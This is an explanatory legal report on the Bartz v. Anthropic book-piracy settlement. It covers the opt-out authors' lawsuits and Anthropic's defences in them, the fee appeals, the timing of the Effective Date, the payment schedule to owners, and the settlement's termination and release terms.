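Writer Beware had identified three lawsuits by July 2026. None is a class action, and together they involve roughly a third of the owners who opted out.

| Case | Plaintiffs | Amount sought | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carreyrou*, filed December 2025 | Six authors at first | Up to $150,000 a work | Mediation due by June 14, 2027 |
| *Gilbert*, filed May 2026 | One author | Statutory damages for one book | Anthropic has denied infringement |
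| *Shakespeare*, filed June 2026 | About 100 authors, estates and publishers | Up to $150,000 a work, plus other damages | Hearing on dismissal set for December 17, 2026 |

John Carreyrou and five other authors sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity together. They accused the companies of copying books from pirate libraries to train AI models, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors File New Lawsuit Against AI Companies Seeking More Money*. The authors said they wanted control of their own cases and did not want a class settlement to resolve them "for pennies on the dollar". Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reported that a judge soon made them pursue each company separately.

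The case against Anthropic is now called *Cambronne, Inc. v. Anthropic*. The two sides have chosen private mediation, but PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) points out that local court rules require parties to choose a process of this kind, so the choice does not mean they are close to settling.

Daniel Gilbert, a co-author of *Hacking World of Warcraft*, is representing himself in a lawsuit against Anthropic in Massachusetts. PayAuthors' *An author who opted out of the Bartz settlement sues Anthropic* (2026) explains that he is suing only for downloading and keeping the book, "not for model training", so his case avoids the issue on which Alsup ruled for Anthropic.

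Gilbert's publisher, Wiley, owns the copyright, so he is suing as a beneficial owner entitled to royalties. He also wants to keep Wiley from taking a share of any award. Their contract divides the proceeds equally if Wiley pursues an infringer, but gives Gilbert everything if he asks Wiley to act and it declines. Gilbert gave Wiley 30 days to decide, and Wiley did not answer in time. Wiley later said it had filed a claim in the settlement, but Gilbert's opt-out had made that claim pointless. A court may have to decide whether filing it counted as pursuing the infringer.

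**Shakespeare.** The largest group is named after Tom Shakespeare, a British sociologist. It also includes Atari co-founder Nolan Bushnell, Esquivel and Castells. They are suing Amodei and Mann personally as well as Anthropic. In their *Complaint for Damages Based on Copyright Infringement* (2026), they argue that downloading the books, keeping them in a central library and uploading them to other BitTorrent users were each unlawful, whatever Anthropic later did in training. Esquivel at first sued only over the uploading while she waited for permission to opt out. If the judge had refused, that claim would probably have failed because the release covers uploading too.

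The plaintiffs' press release, EIN Presswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026), put the number of works at nearly 500, and Anthropic's later filing refers to 875. At $150,000 each, 875 works would come to about $131 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic is paying the class. The plaintiffs also seek damages under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows up to $2,500 or $25,000 per violation, depending on the type.

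### Anthropic's defences in the *Shakespeare* case

Anthropic has asked the judge, P. Casey Pitts, to dismiss the case, mostly with permission for the plaintiffs to revise their complaint. PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026) summarizes its arguments, some of which concern individual books. Anthropic says eight are on the Works List but not on the court's list of opt-outs, so their owners are still in the settlement. It says another 67 are registered in someone else's name, and three plaintiffs have already withdrawn some claims for that reason. Anthropic also wants the plaintiffs to identify any absent co-owners.

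The three-year time limit could bar many more of the claims. Anthropic argues that they are too late if the three years began with the copying, and that a single sentence in the complaint is not enough to invoke the discovery rule for 875 works. It also argues that *Bartz* did not pause the time limit for claims over uploading or the central library, because the *Bartz* complaint did not include them. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reported that Anthropic had previously used the time limit against the amended claims of a group of opt-out authors.

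The last argument is in tension with the settlement, which released Anthropic from claims over uploading and keeping books. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but the factual overlap that justified the release also helps the opt-outs. In *Tosti v. City of Los Angeles* (1985), the Ninth Circuit held that an individual lawsuit need not be identical to the class action to benefit from the pause. The central library was a main subject of Alsup's fair use ruling, so the plaintiffs have a good argument on that claim, though a weaker one on uploading.

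If the limitations period began when the books were copied, the LibGen claims would be too late even with a full pause, so the discovery rule matters most for them. The PiLiMi claims are less likely to be too late. Even without the discovery rule, an owner who opted out at the February deadline could have until about January 2027 to sue over them.

On uploading, Anthropic argues that the plaintiffs identify "no work, no recipient, and no completed transfer". It says any uploading was automatic and other users would have received at most pieces of files. The plaintiffs may need Anthropic's records to answer this, but the company has asked Pitts to pause that part of the evidence-gathering. Both motions are due for a hearing on December 17.

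If the case survives, it will take years. The parties have until June 30, 2027 to gather evidence and until October 29 to ask for rulings without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Pitts sets the schedule in the opt-out authors' BitTorrent suit* (2026). Judge Pitts will not set a trial date until a conference in March 2028. He may also have to decide how to try so many claims, since each plaintiff wants a separate jury trial.

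### Was opting out worth the risk?

An owner who stayed in the settlement gets about $3,127 a book, before any split with a co-owner. An owner who opted out could win anything from nothing to $150,000. If a lawyer takes 40 percent of the award, that owner would need to win about $5,212 a book on average, counting losses as zero, to match the settlement.

| Chance of winning | Award needed per book |
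|---|---|
| Certain | $5,212 |
| One in two | $10,423 |
| One in four | $20,847 |

All three awards are below the ordinary maximum of $30,000, so opting out was not irrational. The small number of books also makes a high award per book much easier to defend. A jury award of $50,000 a book would have cost Anthropic $24 billion for the whole Works List, and a judge might well have reduced it. The same award for 875 books would total about $44 million. A court can also order Anthropic to pay the legal fees of an owner who registered on time and wins.

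But the calculation leaves out the years of waiting and the cost of experts. Owners who opted out also have to prove facts that those in the settlement didn't, such as when Anthropic copied the book. The owner of a book registered in early 2022 may therefore be unable to claim statutory damages over a LibGen copy from June 2021. Anthropic can also argue fair use again.

Opting out made the most sense for an owner with a timely registration, clear title and a lawyer prepared to go to trial. Gilbert had another reason to opt out, because he would have shared the $3,127 with Wiley and at least one other author and received at most a quarter of it under the default split. For an author who opted out mainly because an advertisement mentioned $150,000, the certain payment was probably the better choice.

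## When does the release take effect, and when are owners paid?

The release had taken effect by early September 2026, and the first payments reached owners in the last week of November. Three law firms have appealed over fees, but their appeals have not delayed the release or the payments. Owners are still waiting for roughly the last 30 percent of each award, and owners who disagree about how to split a book's award are waiting for all of it.

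### The Effective Date

Both the release and the payment deadline run from the Effective Date, defined in paragraph 1.15 of the *Class Action Settlement Agreement*. If nobody appeals, it falls one business day after the time to appeal the final judgment expires. If someone appeals, it falls one business day after the last appeal ends with the judgment essentially intact. Any request for reconsideration, petition to the Supreme Court or further proceedings in the trial court must also have ended. Appeals that concern only lawyers' fees or service awards don't delay the Effective Date.

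Waiting for appeals protects Anthropic from having its money paid to owners while a higher court could still cancel the release, and it protects owners from giving up their claims under a deal that might fall through. The wait excludes appeals over lawyers' fees so that those disputes don't delay payments to owners.

Judge Martínez-Olguín entered final judgment on July 20, 2026. The federal rules generally allow 30 days to appeal, so the time ran out on August 19, which would make August 20 the Effective Date. The date could be slightly later, because once one party appeals, other parties have 14 days from that notice to file their own. The first notice came by August 18, which would put the Effective Date at about September 2. In a status report filed on September 2, Class Counsel told the court that both sides agreed the Effective Date had passed, but did not specify the day. The exact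 date makes little difference to owners, because the release covers only conduct up to August 25, 2025, regardless of when it took effect.

The release took effect automatically, before any owner had been paid and while Anthropic still owed $450 million. Under the agreement, a missed payment is not grounds for termination, so owners could not take back their claims if the company paid late.

### Who appealed?

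No class member or objector filed an appeal on time, according to Class Counsel, although the court had received 54 objections and comments. An appeal against the settlement itself could have delayed everyone's payment by a year or more. Under the agreement, owners who opted out and class members who never filed a timely objection gave up the right to appeal.

Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, which represented publishers' interests in the settlement as Publishers' Coordination Counsel, appealed just before the August 19 deadline. They said they would focus on Martínez-Olguín's decision to award them no fees, but their notice covered the whole judgment, "including all prior orders encompassed in that decision" (Cader, 2026, *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*). If they had also challenged the settlement, that would have delayed the Effective Date.

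The broad wording is probably routine, since lawyers normally appeal from a judgment as a whole and narrow the issues in their briefs. Both firms had also signed the settlement agreement, which commits them not to undermine the deal. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers’ Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026) likewise concluded that the appeal would not affect the Effective Date.

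Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard (CDAS), one of the two firms that served as authors' coordination counsel, filed the second appeal. Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) reported that both notices of appeal challenged only the fee portion of the judgment.

The agreement defines the "Fee Award" as fees and costs for class counsel, and none of the three appealing firms is class counsel, so someone could argue that a dispute over their fees falls outside the exclusion. But the agreement also requires coordination counsel to refund money if an appeal reduces the Fee Award, which suggests that the parties meant the term to include their fees. Anthropic and class counsel both read it that way.

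The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on either appeal by early December 2026. If the firms win, their fees could come out of class counsel's $101.6 million or out of the owners' money. Each $10 million taken from the owners would cost them about $22 per claimed book. Class counsel told the court that Anthropic's last instalment would easily cover any reserve the appeals required, so any reduction would come out of the owners' final payment, not the one they have already received.

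**Stacy Werner**, an objector, mailed the court an "Objector's Request to Appeal/Intervene in Appeal", postmarked August 25. The request could matter more than the lawyers' appeals, because an objector can challenge the settlement itself. Class Counsel argued that the judge could reject it without further briefing, since it was not a notice of appeal and any proper notice would now be late.

That is probably right, but Werner could cite *Smith v. Barry* (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that a document can serve as a notice of appeal if it gives the required information, whatever its title. If the 14-day rule applied to Werner, the deadline to appeal was about September 1, so the request might have arrived in time. A court would have to accept both points before the appeal could go ahead.

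Martínez-Olguín does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December. PayAuthors reported that she approved new wording for the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website on September 15. The new wording said the parties agreed that the Effective Date had passed, "assuming that no late-filed appeal is permitted to go forward". JND has since started paying owners, so neither side seems to regard Werner's request as a serious threat.

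### The payment calendar

The agreement called for payments within 28 days of the Effective Date. If that date was August 20, the deadline would have been September 17. But the agreement allowed the court or class counsel to choose a later date, so the November payments were not a breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Martínez-Olguín enters final judgment |
| August 19 | Ordinary deadline to appeal |
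| September 2–4 | JND sends claim summaries |
| November 13 | JND tells owners which books are ready for payment |
| November 20 | Last day to dispute a scheduled payment |
| Week of November 23 | JND sends the first payments |
| December 20 | Anthropic's last instalment falls due |

In the summer, class counsel said that payments would not start until at least the end of the year and that an appeal could delay them further, as Pawlak (2026) told textbook authors in *Bartz v Anthropic*. By September 2, counsel were promising payments by November 15.

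JND extended the period for contesting the shares from 30 to 60 days, which gave owners the extra weeks they needed to sort out who owned what. For the last summaries, the deadline moved to November 3, less than two weeks before the promised payment date.

The extension probably explains why the date slipped. According to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026), the two sides told the court on October 23 they expected JND to send notices of the agreed splits by November 13 and the first payments in the week of November 23. They also asked to add more guidance to the website because class members kept asking how the claims process and online portal worked.

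Powers quotes the November email, which told owners to do nothing if they agreed with the splits. Owners who disagreed could submit disputes only once, so they needed to check every book before sending the form. Even an owner who did nothing could miss the first round of payments if a co-owner disputed the book. Powers complains that the email emphasized disputes so much that owners might think they had to do something to get paid.

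### Did the first payments go out, and for how many books?

Payments have gone out. The novelist Courtney Milan confirmed receiving one, according to Faisal, who cites a November 26 report in The Verge. Faisal also reports that Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, is passing its share of the settlement on to the writers. The company put that share at about $1.2 million for roughly 400 books, or $3,000 each. That is close to the full award and more than the first payment of $2,203.56, so it must include money that Anthropic has not yet deposited.

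It isn't clear how many books JND has paid for. Faisal's figure of nearly 450,000 matches the total number of claimed books, 449,731, but JND left disputed books and claims without complete payment details out of the first round. The true number must therefore be lower, perhaps by a lot, given how many authors found mistakes in their publishers' claims.

Class Counsel expected the escrow account to hold about $1.083 billion by mid-November, including about $33 million in interest. Fees, expenses and the reserve would leave about $991 million of that for owners. JND keeps the money for unpaid books in escrow, about $22 million for every 10,000 books it left out of the first round.

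A better count should come in the accounting that the agreement requires the parties to file with the court within 21 days after the payments. The agreement does not make clear whether they must file one after each round of payments or only after the last. Under the court's standard guidance, the accounting should include the number of class members who received money and the number of uncashed checks.

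### When will the rest arrive?

Anthropic's last $450 million, plus interest, is due on December 20, 2026, because its stock market listing brought the deadline forward. The agreement sets the deadline 30 days after the offering closed. Faisal counts from the first day of trading, which was a day earlier, and puts the date at about December 19. December 20 is a Sunday, so the money may arrive on the Friday before or the Monday after. If Anthropic used the full 30-day grace period, it would have until January 19, 2027 to pay without the penalty rate of interest.

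The agreement sets no separate deadline for passing this money on to owners. Faisal reports that the Authors Guild expects JND to send it quickly once Anthropic pays. The first round took about three months after the Effective Date, but JND spent most of that time checking the splits, which it doesn't have to repeat for books it has already paid for. Early 2027 is therefore a reasonable guess for when the owners of those books will be paid.

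Owners in a dispute may wait longer to be paid. The 60-day period was for exchanging evidence and trying to agree, but owners did not have to finish by then. If the special master has to decide, JND will pay in a later round. If that round comes after Anthropic's last deposit, the owners could receive the whole award at once.

A few owners who missed the claims deadline may also be paid. Class Counsel said in September that they would send these late requests to the court for review. Accepting them would reduce everyone else's share, but only slightly if there are as few as counsel described.

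### What would happen if a court reversed the approval?

An appeals court is now unlikely to reverse the judgment, because the only appeals filed on time concern fees. If it did reverse the judgment or change it in an important way, the settlement would not end automatically. Either side could terminate it by giving written notice within ten days, but both sides would first have to try mediation. They could also agree in writing to continue with the settlement.

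| Event | Who may terminate? |
|---|---|
| The trial court refuses to approve the settlement | Either side |
| An appeals court materially changes or reverses the judgment | Either side |
| Owners opt out more than the agreed number of books | Anthropic only |
| The trial court narrows or broadens the release | Neither side |
| A court changes the lawyers' fees or service awards | Neither side |

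Termination would put both sides back where they stood on September 5, 2025, when they signed the agreement. Anthropic would get back the Settlement Fund and its earnings within 28 days, minus taxes and administration costs. The release would lapse, and the parties would have five days to propose a new trial schedule. Owners would regain their claims but again face the risks of a trial, and Anthropic could again ask the Ninth Circuit to undo the class certification.

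These terms work best if the reversal comes before the Effective Date, while the money is still in escrow. If a court allowed a late appeal and Werner won it, much of the fund would already have been paid to owners. The agreement requires the lawyers to repay any fees they lose on appeal, but it has no similar clause for owners. A court would have to decide whether Anthropic could recover money from hundreds of thousands of authors and publishers. That is a good practical reason to doubt that a court would allow a late appeal.

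**Changes to the release.** In paragraph 7.3, the parties accepted that the court would have the final say on what the release covers, and neither side could withdraw if the court changed it. If Alsup had removed the word "scanning", for example, Anthropic would still have owed $1.5 billion but could have been sued over its scans. Class counsel would also have been bound if he had added claims over AI output. Owners could still have opted out if the change came before the February 2026 deadline. A later change would probably have required a new notice and another chance to opt out.

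Anthropic may have accepted this risk because judges look closely at releases in class settlements, as one did with Google's in 2011. Without paragraph 7.3, even a modest correction to the release could have let one side abandon the deal and try for better terms. Anthropic could also be fairly confident of keeping the release of the piracy claims, which it needed most, because a judge was unlikely to remove them from a settlement about piracy.

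Paragraph 7.3 is less clear about changes made on appeal. It refers to "the Court", which the agreement defines as the trial court, so Anthropic could argue that it may terminate the agreement if the Ninth Circuit narrows the release. Class counsel could reply that the paragraph overrides the ordinary grounds for termination, including changes by an appeals court. The definition gives Anthropic the better argument, but neither trial judge changed the release and nobody filed a timely appeal against it.
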